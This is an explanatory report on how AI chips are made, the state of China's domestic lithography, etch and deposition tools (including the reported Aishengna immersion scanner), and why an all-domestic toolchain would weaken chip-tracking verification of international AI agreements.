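# China's domestic chipmaking tools and the verification of AI treaties

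## How chips are printed and why treaty proposals rely on toolmakers

An AI chip is an integrated circuit designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Making one takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, a few of which are made by only one or two companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Dutch government blocked the sale of these scanners to China in 2019 at the US government's urging, and China is now trying to replace all American, European and Japanese chipmaking equipment with its own.

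The same machines matter to proposals for an international agreement on AI. If governments agreed to limit the development of powerful AI, each would want to check that the others complied, and a common proposal is to keep count of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because a state could spread one training run over many sites, a hidden site may be hard to detect, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They propose locating the chips at some starting point, for example by monitoring the fabs (chip factories) that make them, and then keeping track of them. A verifier would still have to know that it had found every fab. As long as every advanced fab needs foreign machines, the firms that sell those machines can help confirm this, but they could not do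 so for a fab equipped entirely with Chinese machines.

### From wafer to AI chip

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, and a set of photomasks, each of which holds the pattern for one printing step, like a stencil. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography scanner exposes the resist to ultraviolet light in the pattern of the mask. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, an etch tool removes the film beneath the gaps, and the fab washes off the remaining resist. Between these steps, other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat and implant impurities that change the silicon's electrical properties. Metrology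 and inspection tools measure the wafer throughout, because a defect costs less the earlier the fab finds it.

The cycle repeats until the transistors are complete, then repeats for the wiring above them. The Kirin 9030 is a Huawei phone processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut one open for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and found fourteen layers of metal wiring. A fault in any layer can ruin the chip. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and it varies widely between manufacturers. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields of 10–20% for Samsung's 3 nm process and 60–80% for the rival process at Taiwan's TSMC.

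The finished wafer usually goes to another plant, which cuts it into individual chips, tests them and packages the good ones. Packaging gives a chip a protective case, and for an AI chip it also joins the processor to its memory. In Nvidia's H100, TSMC mounts the processor close to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data can move between them quickly. The leading makers of this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also use deposition, lithography and etch. A country that wants to make AI chips on its own therefore needs tools for logic fabs, memory fabs and advanced packaging.

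ASML and Japan's Nikon make immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the generation before EUV, which still print most fine layers. The American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials are among the main suppliers of etch and deposition tools, as is Japan's Tokyo Electron for deposition. KLA, also American, leads in metrology. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) uses "chokepoints" to mean inputs that advanced chipmaking requires and that only the United States and its allies sell. Its list also includes photomasks, photoresists and design software.

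### What one exposure can print

How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light and on how much of that light its optics can collect and focus. Engineers usually apply the rule to a row of parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that, or roughly the width of one line. In this form, the equation in ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* reads:

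$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures the light-gathering power of the optics. The coefficient $k_1$ covers everything else a chipmaker can do to sharpen the image. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* gives two examples: lighting the mask at an angle, and altering the mask's pattern so that it prints correctly. For a single exposure, $k_1$ cannot go below 0.25.

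Immersion DUV uses light of 193 nm, with a film of water between lens and wafer. The water raises the aperture to 1.35, where ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* puts the ceiling without it at 1. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb it, lenses included, so EUV scanners work with mirrors in a vacuum, and the standard models have an aperture of only 0.33. At the physical limit the two come out as follows:

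$$\text{Immersion DUV: } 0.25 \times \frac{193}{1.35} = 35.7 \text{ nm}$$

$$\text{EUV: } 0.25 \times \frac{13.5}{0.33} = 10.2 \text{ nm}$$

EUV loses a factor of four on the aperture and gains a factor of fourteen on the wavelength.

Factories operate at $k_1$ values somewhat above the limit. In 2010, Benschop of ASML presented slides giving values of 0.27–0.30 for flash memory and 0.40–0.44 for logic chips, whose patterns are less regular. On its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page, ASML rates this immersion scanner's resolution at 38 nm, which corresponds to a $k_1$ of about 0.27 and a pitch of 76 nm.

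A "7 nm" chip needs much tighter lines than that, although the name only marks a generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip. Two firms have independently examined SMIC's newest process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) placed it in the 7 nm class, well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured its tightest wiring at a pitch of 32.5 nm, a half-pitch of about 16 nm. Solving the formula for $k_1$ shows that an immersion scanner would need a value of 0.11 to print that in one exposure. This is less than half the physical minimum, so no improvement in masks or lighting would make it possible. An EUV scanner would need about 0.40, which is ordinary for logic. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are also too fine for a single immersion exposure. One exposure isn't enough until the fifth layer, where the pitch widens to about 80 nm.

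### Multi-patterning

SMIC has no EUV scanners and makes these layers by multi-patterning, building one dense layer through several rounds of printing or etching. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, then does the same for the lines in between. Another version, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, deposits a film over them and etches it back until it remains only on the side walls. Removing the ridges leaves two lines for every ridge, and doing this twice leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, printing ridges 128 nm apart, which is easy for an immersion scanner, to get fins 32 nm apart.

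The method produces long unbroken lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them where the circuit needs breaks. imec, a Belgian research institute, compared the options for the tightest wiring of a 5 nm-class process. With immersion, the fab would use quadruple patterning for the lines and three more masks for the breaks. With EUV, it could try to print the whole layer in one exposure, though the pattern might be less accurate.

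Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reported in about 2016 that ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a complete 7 nm process with immersion alone and 9 with EUV. ASML was selling EUV scanners at the time, so its comparison may favor EUV. Intel's director of lithography, Mark Phillips, was more cautious in the same article. He thought an EUV exposure was cost-effective only if it replaced at least three immersion masks, along with other process steps.

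Machines other than the scanner do much of the extra work in multi-patterning. In quadruple patterning, deposition and etch set the final width of the lines and gaps, and Rick Gottscho of Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that three dimensions must be identical. A country without EUV therefore needs better deposition and etch tools than a country with EUV to make the same generation of chip.

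### Why overlay and throughput decide the cost

Overlay is the distance, in nanometres, by which one printed pattern is misaligned with an earlier one. Suppose a fab prints lines at a 40 nm pitch in two passes, with 20 nm gaps between them. If the second pass lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. ASML quotes an overlay of 2.5 nm between matched machines for the NXT:1980Fi, and sells that scanner for layers just above the most sensitive ones. Chipmakers want a smaller overlay for the most sensitive layers. Raaijmakers (2021) reported that the overlay of ASML's best immersion scanners had fallen from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm. *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* (van Gerven) describes an EUV model with an overlay of 0.9 nm.

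Tom's Hardware, writing about N+3, noted that yield in the wiring layers can collapse abruptly once misalignment and other variations exceed what the design allows. Extra lithography steps make such a collapse harder to avoid. If each step independently spoiled 1% of the chips (a figure invented for illustration), 91% would still work after 9 steps and 71% after 34.

Throughput, the number of wafers a tool processes in an hour, determines how many scanners a fab must buy. The NXT:1980Fi handles 330 wafers an hour. If each wafer needs 34 passes, one scanner can complete the lithography for fewer than 10 wafers an hour, or about 7,000 a month if it never stops. An EUV scanner running at 220 wafers an hour with 9 passes per wafer would complete about 24 an hour. Real fabs do worse, since machines break down and coarser layers also need printing. A new scanner maker has to get speed and precision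 right at the same time, because an accurate machine that runs at a third of ASML's speed makes every wafer more expensive, and a fast one with poor overlay produces scrap. Raaijmakers reported that ASML cut overlay from 3 nm to 1 nm while raising throughput from 175 to 295 wafers an hour.

### What a foreign supplier gives a verifier

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could put an upper bound on a fab's output by counting its lithography machines or even measuring its floor area. It adds that identifying an ASML EUV scanner on site would show fairly easily what kind of chips the fab could make. Inspectors have to find the fab first, and a foreign toolmaker can help them find it in three ways.

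ASML has records of how many scanners it has built, of which model, and to whom it shipped them. The appendix on AI chips in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has states declare both AI chips and the machines that make them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid any transfer of such machines without authorisation and tracking. A state's declaration is more useful if inspectors can compare it with sales records that the state did not write. However, those records name the buyer, who may not be the real user. IAPS describes how Huawei used networks of affiliated companies to get older ASML immersion scanners.

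The supplier also stays in contact with the machine after the sale. Lithography scanners drift as light heats and distorts their optics, and thousands of actuators continually correct for changes of a few nanometres. ASML advertises that its *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* holds its overlay without regular maintenance of the wafer table, which suggests that earlier models need that maintenance. Engineers who service a scanner on site learn where it is and whether it is running, and orders for spare parts give a rough idea of how heavily it is used. The idea that this knowledge could be used for verification is mostly an inference from how the industry works. Toolmakers' service records are not among the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list. The closest is whistleblowing, where they mention contractors as possible informants.

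Finally, the supplier or its government can refuse a sale. The United States requires licences for specific tools, buyers and uses, and its foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to tools that other countries make with American technology. Refusal can limit the number of fabs even where nobody can inspect them, which matters in China, where American officials need the state's permission to check how a buyer uses a tool. But refusal also makes verification harder. Each refusal gives Chinese fabs a stronger reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, as Grunewald and Phenicie observe of the controls on AI chips and foreign fabs, and a fab that has switched no longer appears in foreign sales records or receives foreign engineers. Export controls can therefore slow chip production for years while reducing the information that a later treaty would depend on.

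Wasil and colleagues briefly acknowledge this gap in a table of ways to evade each verification method, which lists local chip manufacture as a way to evade customs data. But a fab in China that runs on imported scanners can still be traced through the toolmakers. If it switches to Chinese tools, how much can still be traced depends on how much of those tools is made in China.

### Three meanings of "domestic"

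News reports often call a tool domestic if a Chinese company assembled it in China, even though it may contain a foreign laser, foreign lenses or foreign motion stages. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that toolmakers often buy crucial components from other firms. ASML, for example, has bought its optics from the German firm Zeiss since the late 1980s. If China assembles a scanner around an imported lens, ASML has no record of it, but the lens maker has a record of the sale and can refuse the next order. The verifier would then need information from suppliers further up the supply chain instead of from ASML.

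A stricter meaning is that the main subsystems are Chinese too: the light source, the optics, the stages, and the sensors that align the wafer. Those subsystems may still contain foreign parts, such as optical glass, bearings, valves or control chips. The firms that make such parts usually sell to many industries and may not know what a buyer is building, so an order for precision bearings is far weaker evidence of a scanner than an order for a lithography lens.

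In the strictest sense, a domestic tool never needs foreign parts, materials or service, including replacement parts years after installation and everyday supplies such as photoresist. Only then does no foreign firm hold records, visit the site or have anything to withhold. For foreign suppliers to have no view into a whole fab, it needs an all-domestic toolchain, in which every machine meets this standard, including the etch, deposition and metrology tools as well as the scanner.

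Descriptions of chips also commonly use the looser senses. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the Huawei phone chip that drew wide attention in 2023 as "indigenously" fabricated, although it was made with foreign equipment. The Kirin 9030 Pro that Ahmad and Wagner took apart had Samsung memory stacked on top of it. IAPS reports that China still relies on stockpiled imports for lithography. A fab that uses stockpiled foreign machines and spares may have no current dealings with any supplier, although old sales records would still give a verifier some idea of the stockpile's size.

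## The Aishengna immersion scanner

In late July 2026, two news organisations reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV scanners, which until then only ASML and Nikon had sold. If the reports are right, Chinese fabs could soon have scanners that appear in neither company's sales records. But the evidence comes mostly from a few anonymous sources, and earlier Chinese scanner projects have a poor record of reaching the factory.

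### SMEE's dry scanners

Most of that record belongs to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces its history. SMEE's first goal, under a state technology programme, was a dry ArF scanner, which uses the same 193 nm light as an immersion scanner but has air beneath the lens. SMEE fell well short, and the state renewed the effort in 2008. In the early 2010s the company earned about $50 million from a KrF scanner, which uses 248 nm light, before dropping it for lack of interest. Only its i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and print coarser patterns, have sold steadily. Most of SMEE's machines appear to have gone into packaging plants. In 2025 it moved its packaging-equipment business into a separate company, AMIES, to concentrate on scanners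 for fabs.

Accounts of the SSA600, SMEE's dry ArF scanner, conflict. SMEE had a prototype in 2011, and AI Futures Project found no evidence that it ever shipped any. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* calls the SSA600 SMEE's most advanced shipping product and says it was in mass production by May 2025. But a 2026 Tom's Hardware article by the same journalist, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, states that the SSA600 never reached sustained sales.

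The few accounts from inside fabs are negative. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, published in 2025, an executive at a Chinese toolmaker recalled asking a client about an SMEE scanner in its plant and being told that the machine had been there for a year and still didn't work properly. This is a second-hand account of one machine, but it fits what a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023, that academics had verified the domestic scanners but no chipmaker had dared to run one.

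### The SSA/800

SMEE intended its immersion scanner, the SSA/800, for 28 nm chips, an older generation that such a scanner can print with single exposures. According to AI Futures Project, an SMEE shareholder announced online in December 2023 that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. One of the Tom's Hardware articles attributes the deleted claim to state media and adds that SMEE has never deployed the scanner. AI Futures Project thinks that SMEE may have some prototypes but that the SSA/800 exists mostly in statements and rumours.

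The contrary evidence is weak. A post on the SemiWiki forum, *Can China Build a Self-Sufficient Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain Without ASML?*, cites Nikkei and the Japanese outlet Newswitch for a list of developments that includes SMEE "reportedly validating" 28 nm immersion tools. The post is third-hand, and "validating" may mean that SMEE was testing a machine on its own premises. That machine could even be the Aishengna scanner, since some of SMEE's engineers reportedly work on it now. None of these accounts names a customer that received an SSA/800, so SMEE most likely never delivered one to a production line.

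The model number caused another false alarm in December 2025, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology announced a contract with SMEE for a scanner called the SSC800/10 and some observers took it for the 28 nm machine. It was a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, priced at about 110 million yuan ($16 million). That is far behind ASML's NXT:1980Fi, which has an overlay of 2.5 nm. A contract like this is much better evidence than a shareholder's post because it commits the seller to specific figures.

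### Yuliangsheng and Huawei

Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology, a start-up apparently founded in 2022, has made faster progress with immersion. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) names SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker that spun out of Huawei, as one of Yuliangsheng's shareholders. Two people told Nikkei Asia that Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng were jointly developing China's first immersion scanner, and others told it that SMEE and several research institutes were lending staff and technical help.

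In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype. *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) attributes the story to two anonymous sources. The machine could reportedly make 28 nm chips, or 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025) notes that most of its components were Chinese but some came from abroad. heise online's *7 nanometers* notes that the scanner wouldn't let SMIC make finer chips than it already could, though it could replace some of SMIC's ASML machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Yuliangsheng had delivered three scanners for testing by late 2025, but there is no official confirmation.

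*Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser that backs lithography suppliers and connects them with chipmakers such as SMIC. Besides its link to Yuliangsheng, Huawei has built a large research centre in Shanghai and recruited people from ASML and TSMC. A new scanner maker needs parts suppliers and a fab willing to test its machines, and Huawei has ties to both. Huawei also has a direct interest in the result because SMIC makes its processors.

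### The July 2026 reports

The news that production had begun came on 27 July 2026, in The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. The article did not name the manufacturer. Reuters did so the next day, in a report by Potkin that identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. ASML's shares had fallen more than 8% by then. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so the claims about it depend on other kinds of evidence:

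| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A state-backed Shanghai company is making immersion scanners | Two anonymous people (The Information) and one anonymous person (Potkin), who may be one of the same two |
| That company is Aishengna | One anonymous person (Potkin) |
| Aishengna took in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | The same person |
| It dates from August 2023, with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital and two state-owned shareholders | Corporate records |
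| It shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng | Corporate and recruitment records |
| It plans about 5 machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027 | The Information's report, with no company confirmation |
| SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will receive machines in 2026 | Two anonymous people, with no comment from the three chipmakers |

The corporate records are the most reliable evidence here, but they don't show whether Aishengna has finished a scanner. They do make parts of the anonymous account more believable. The shared address fits the claim that Yuliangsheng's engineers joined the company. One of the two shareholders is Shanghai Electric Holding, and *我国前道光刻装备自主化阶段性成果，上海微电子新一代光刻机模型亮相*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists SMEE as part of the Shanghai Electric group. Neither Huawei nor SiCarrier is a shareholder, so any influence Huawei has over Aishengna does not come from direct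 ownership.

The competing projects were also under pressure to merge. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. Tom's Hardware interprets Aishengna as the first result. Combining the teams saves money and talent but leaves fewer alternatives if this design fails.

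The reports disagree about how far Aishengna has got. The Information and Reuters wrote of "mass production", whereas Li (2026), in *China's DUV shock*, wrote of "limited production", which better describes five machines a year. Potkin reported on 28 July that deliveries would come later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. DIGITIMES may have had better information, or it may have counted earlier prototypes or treated the plan for the year as complete. ASML's shipping records would settle this for an ASML scanner, but no foreign company has equivalent records for Aishengna.

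A verifier can draw two lessons from this. Aishengna existed for almost three years, with a billion dollars of capital, before the international press connected it to immersion scanners. But it left traces in company registers and job advertisements, and people who knew about it talked to reporters.

### What SMEE showed in November 2026

From October to mid-November 2026, no reports appeared of a confirmed delivery of the immersion scanner or of production wafers made with it. In November, SMEE exhibited a transparent cutaway model of its latest dry scanner platform at the China International Import Expo in Shanghai. *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), in the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, gives the model names as SSC800 for the KrF scanner and SSB800 for the i-line scanner. These names also confirm what the "800" in the ministry's contract meant.

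SMEE claims that more than 90% of these machines' key components are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* also reports the company's claims that several machines have supported the output of more than ten million wafers in Chinese fabs and operate more than 92% of the time. SMEE says the machines match foreign rivals in imaging quality and are "closing in" on overlay and throughput, which implies that they still lag on those two measures.

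A model at a trade fair can't confirm any of this. The wafer figure wouldn't require a large fleet. At an assumed 100 wafers an hour for 92% of the year, one scanner would process about 800,000 wafers, so a dozen could process about ten million in a year. If the claim is true, SMEE has made real progress since the client's complaint in Nikkei Asia, and Chinese fabs now use its scanners for routine work.

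Such machines would be useful in an all-domestic fab, which needs dry scanners for its coarser layers, but they can't replace immersion scanners. Even with the highest aperture possible in air, KrF light can't print lines narrower than 62 nm, and SMEE's contract promised only 110 nm. Song Zhongping, a Hong Kong researcher, welcomed the display as a breakthrough but told reporters that a clear gap with ASML remained in resolution and overlay. In HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*, he added that it was too early to speak of a fully domestic chip industry, because the hard part is making a whole production line work together.

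### How far behind ASML is it?

Nobody has published throughput, overlay or yield figures for the Aishengna scanner or shown the machine in public. The main technical comparison comes from the Financial Times, which likened Yuliangsheng's prototype to ASML's NXT:1950i. Tom's Hardware dates that scanner to 2008, and AI Futures Project puts its first shipments in 2009. AI Futures Project instead compares the prototype with ASML's systems of 2007, and expects Yuliangsheng's planned 2027 production model to resemble the NXT:1950i.

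Current immersion scanners have the same lens aperture as the NXT:1950i, so they differ from it mainly in accuracy and speed. An optimistic assumption for a first model is that the Aishengna scanner performs like ASML's best immersion scanners of 2010, soon after the NXT:1950i appeared. In that case, by Raaijmakers's figures, a fab would need about 1.7 Aishengna scanners to do the work of one ASML scanner from 2021, and their overlay error would be three times as large.

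The comparison also casts doubt on the claim that the scanner can make 7 nm chips. According to AI Futures Project, the NXT:1950i could make chips down to 22 nm with double patterning. ASML's first 7 nm-capable immersion scanner was the NXT:1980Di of 2015, which China has imported in large numbers. With more exposures, an older design could print 7 nm patterns and perhaps produce a few working chips. AI Futures Project thinks Yuliangsheng's tool would still need more development before it could make 7 nm chips in high volume.

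The planned numbers are small too. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, so Aishengna's five would be just under 4% of that. If ASML raises its capacity by 30% in 2027, as it intends, Aishengna's 20 machines would equal about 12% of ASML's output. That would still be more than Nikon has sold recently. Nikon sold 11 immersion systems in its 2024 fiscal year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware.

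China's past imports are perhaps the better measure of its needs. It bought about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. If Aishengna can get enough components to make 20 immersion scanners in 2027, they would replace a meaningful part of those imports. Delays at Japanese suppliers have reportedly held 2026 output to about five.

### From delivery to production

Before a chipmaker uses a new scanner in production, it qualifies the machine, testing it until engineers trust it with wafers that the company will sell. Neither Aishengna nor its customers have described their qualification programme, but the work generally follows the same order.

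Engineers assemble the scanner in the clean room and connect it to its laser and to a coater track, which spreads photoresist on the wafer, bakes it, and develops the pattern after exposure. Fabs buy the track and scanner together because the two have to match mechanically and thermally, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers then run test wafers to see whether the scanner stays in focus, delivers an even dose of light, and puts the same pattern in the same place each time. Next, they set up the process for one layer by printing its pattern at many combinations of focus and dose, measuring the results, and looking for settings that still work when conditions drift a little. Changing the resist or moving to another layer means repeating much of this.

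The scanner also has to work with the machines the fab already owns. Every lens distorts its image slightly, and a pattern from an Aishengna scanner may have to line up with one that an ASML scanner printed underneath. Engineers measure the mismatch across the wafer and correct what they can. They then split batches of real wafers, printing one layer of some on the new scanner and running the rest entirely through trusted machines. Once the chips are finished, the fab compares the two groups' electrical behaviour and yield. If the new scanner does well enough, the fab starts using it for that layer in small volumes and tracks how often it breaks down before using it for harder layers.

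Waiting for finished chips takes much of the time. If a wafer takes three months to pass through the whole fab, a fault that shows up only in the final test takes three months to find, and confirming the repair takes another three. Two years allow only about eight such passes in sequence. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's prototype by September 2025 and aimed to bring it into production lines from 2027, which implies a similar wait.

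AI Futures Project gives reasons why qualification could take longer in China. Engineers at a less experienced chipmaker may struggle to tell whether the scanner or some other process step caused a fault. Where yields are already low, they also have fewer good wafers to learn from. But Chinese fabs are now unusually willing to help local toolmakers. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share data and settings from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. SMIC and CXMT have reportedly kept testing domestic equipment even though it significantly reduced their yields.

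It's unclear how much of this work the Aishengna scanner has already been through, because the reports say only that Yuliangsheng's team joined Aishengna. If the scanner is essentially the Yuliangsheng prototype, SMIC has been learning about it since 2025, and production in 2027 is conceivable. If Aishengna changed the lens, stage or light source, many tests would have to be repeated. Two years of testing after a late-2026 delivery would put production in late 2028.

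Orders won't be a reliable sign of success either. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so they may buy scanners they wouldn't otherwise choose. Production wafers with published throughput and yield, the first marker Tom's Hardware proposes, would be much stronger evidence.

### Forecasts

AI Futures Project expects a domestic immersion scanner capable of 7 nm production to enter large-scale commercial use in about 2035. It uses two methods, both based on ASML's history. The first starts from the time the whole industry took, which was thirty years from Nikon's first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding thirty years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Starting instead from ASML's first KrF scanner in 1991 makes the interval 27 years, and adding that to the date of SMEE's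 first KrF scanner, 2011, gives 2038. The second method treats the 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took 8 more years to sell a 7 nm-capable scanner, and TSMC used immersion for 7 nm production 11 years after 2007, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

Both methods assume that China will move at ASML's pace, so their similar answers are only limited evidence that either is right. China could move faster, because a latecomer can copy known solutions, take apart imported machines and hire experienced engineers. Yuliangsheng apparently went from its founding to a prototype under test at SMIC in about three years, which SMEE didn't manage in twenty. But China could also move more slowly, because ASML could draw on excellent suppliers, while China is still developing its own.

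Others expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. These views conflict less than they appear to, since a country could build many scanners good enough for 28 nm chips years before it had one suited to 7 nm production at scale. The July reports don't refute the 2035 forecast either, because AI Futures Project had already taken Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production in 2027 into account.

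Treaty verifiers would have to worry about undeclared fabs before 2035. AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale commercial production and deliberately ignores machines that can make only a few working chips. A government that wanted an undeclared fab could accept slow scanners and poor yields that a business would reject. It could start as soon as a domestic scanner was accurate enough for the hardest layers, if it also had the other machines the fab needed.

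## Chinese etch, deposition and metrology tools

An undeclared fab could not make chips with a scanner alone. China is much further along with most of the other necessary tools than with lithography. Its toolmakers are strongest in etch, deposition and cleaning. Apart from scanners, they are weakest in coater tracks, which apply and develop the photoresist, and in the machines that measure and inspect wafers.

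### The main toolmakers

Naura Technology Group, a state-backed company, sells the widest range of tools: etchers, deposition tools, cleaning machines and the furnaces that grow oxide films on wafers. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that puts Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, up from eighth in 2022. According to Tom's Hardware, Naura took in 27.1 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

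Naura reportedly supplies more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) states that Naura had recently deployed its etchers at 14 nm and, according to two people, was testing them on a 7 nm line at SMIC. Qualifying a new etch or deposition tool on a leading-edge line usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. If the tests began in late 2025, Naura's etchers could enter 7 nm production in the second half of 2027.

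Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) specialises in plasma etching, which removes material with an electrically charged gas. Its capacitive etchers drive ions hard at the wafer and are suited to cutting deep holes through insulators, while its inductive etchers give finer control over narrow lines. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 capacitive and 1,025 inductive chambers were in use at the end of 2024. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6% in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion). The company has also moved into deposition. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that it has developed 54 types of machine.

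Reports differ on how advanced AMEC's etchers are. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (January 2026) reported that a 5 nm AMEC etcher had entered validation at TSMC. A month later, TrendForce reported that AMEC was verifying 14 nm equipment at SMIC. Both could be true, because a fab qualifies an etcher for particular steps, and even a 5 nm line has some easy steps.

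Chinese fabs' purchases are better evidence when the fabs can choose between domestic and foreign tools. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon et al., 2026), a survey from the broker Bernstein, found that Lam Research's revenue in China rose 36% in 2025, while Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's fell. It attributes the difference mainly to demand from advanced logic fabs, where Lam has a larger share and can still legally sell most of its etchers. So Chinese etchers had not displaced Lam's on the most advanced lines.

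ACM Research makes cleaning and plating machines. It is listed in the United States but does most of its work in Shanghai. Its sales grew 15.2% in 2025, to $901 million. It has won orders for cleaning tools for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines.

SiCarrier, the Huawei spin-off with a stake in Yuliangsheng, is the hardest of the four to assess. It showed about 30 tools for etch, deposition, metrology and testing at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, and reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan in orders by that September. American Affairs says that SiCarrier claims to have tools in production or qualification at most of China's advanced fabs, but that its size, revenue and customers are unverified.

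### What "35% domestic" measures

The most quoted measure of China's progress is the share held by domestic tools, which reached 35% in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above a 30% target. The figure comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, but it reached the English-language press third-hand. TrendForce took it from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. The accompanying figures are over 40% for etch and thin-film deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography.

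Tom's Hardware calls the 35% a share of fab purchases, but it probably isn't a share of spending. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, gives two figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights: 35% of machines installed and about 23% of the money spent on new ones. Other estimates by value are close to the lower figure. Bernstein's is 21%, and Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) gives 23.2%. If Chinese machines were 35% of the total by number and 22% by value, the average Chinese machine cost about half as much as the average import:

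$$\frac{0.22/0.35}{0.78/0.65} \approx 0.52$$

Chinese toolmakers charge less for similar machines, and the most expensive machines, the scanners, are nearly all imports.

"Installed" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to all the machines in Chinese fabs or only to those added during the year. If the fabs added a fifth to their stock of machines in 2025, 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese for the domestic share of the whole stock to rise from 25% to 35%. The 35% therefore more likely describes machines installed during the year.

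The estimates for each type of tool differ even more. The last column of this table comes from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Tool type | Industry association, via TrendForce | Share of Chinese spending, Lin and colleagues | Share of world sales, CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etch | over 40% | 31% | 10.2% (with cleaning) |
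| Deposition | over 40% | 27% | 9.8% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | 10% | – |
| Ion implantation | – | 13% | – |
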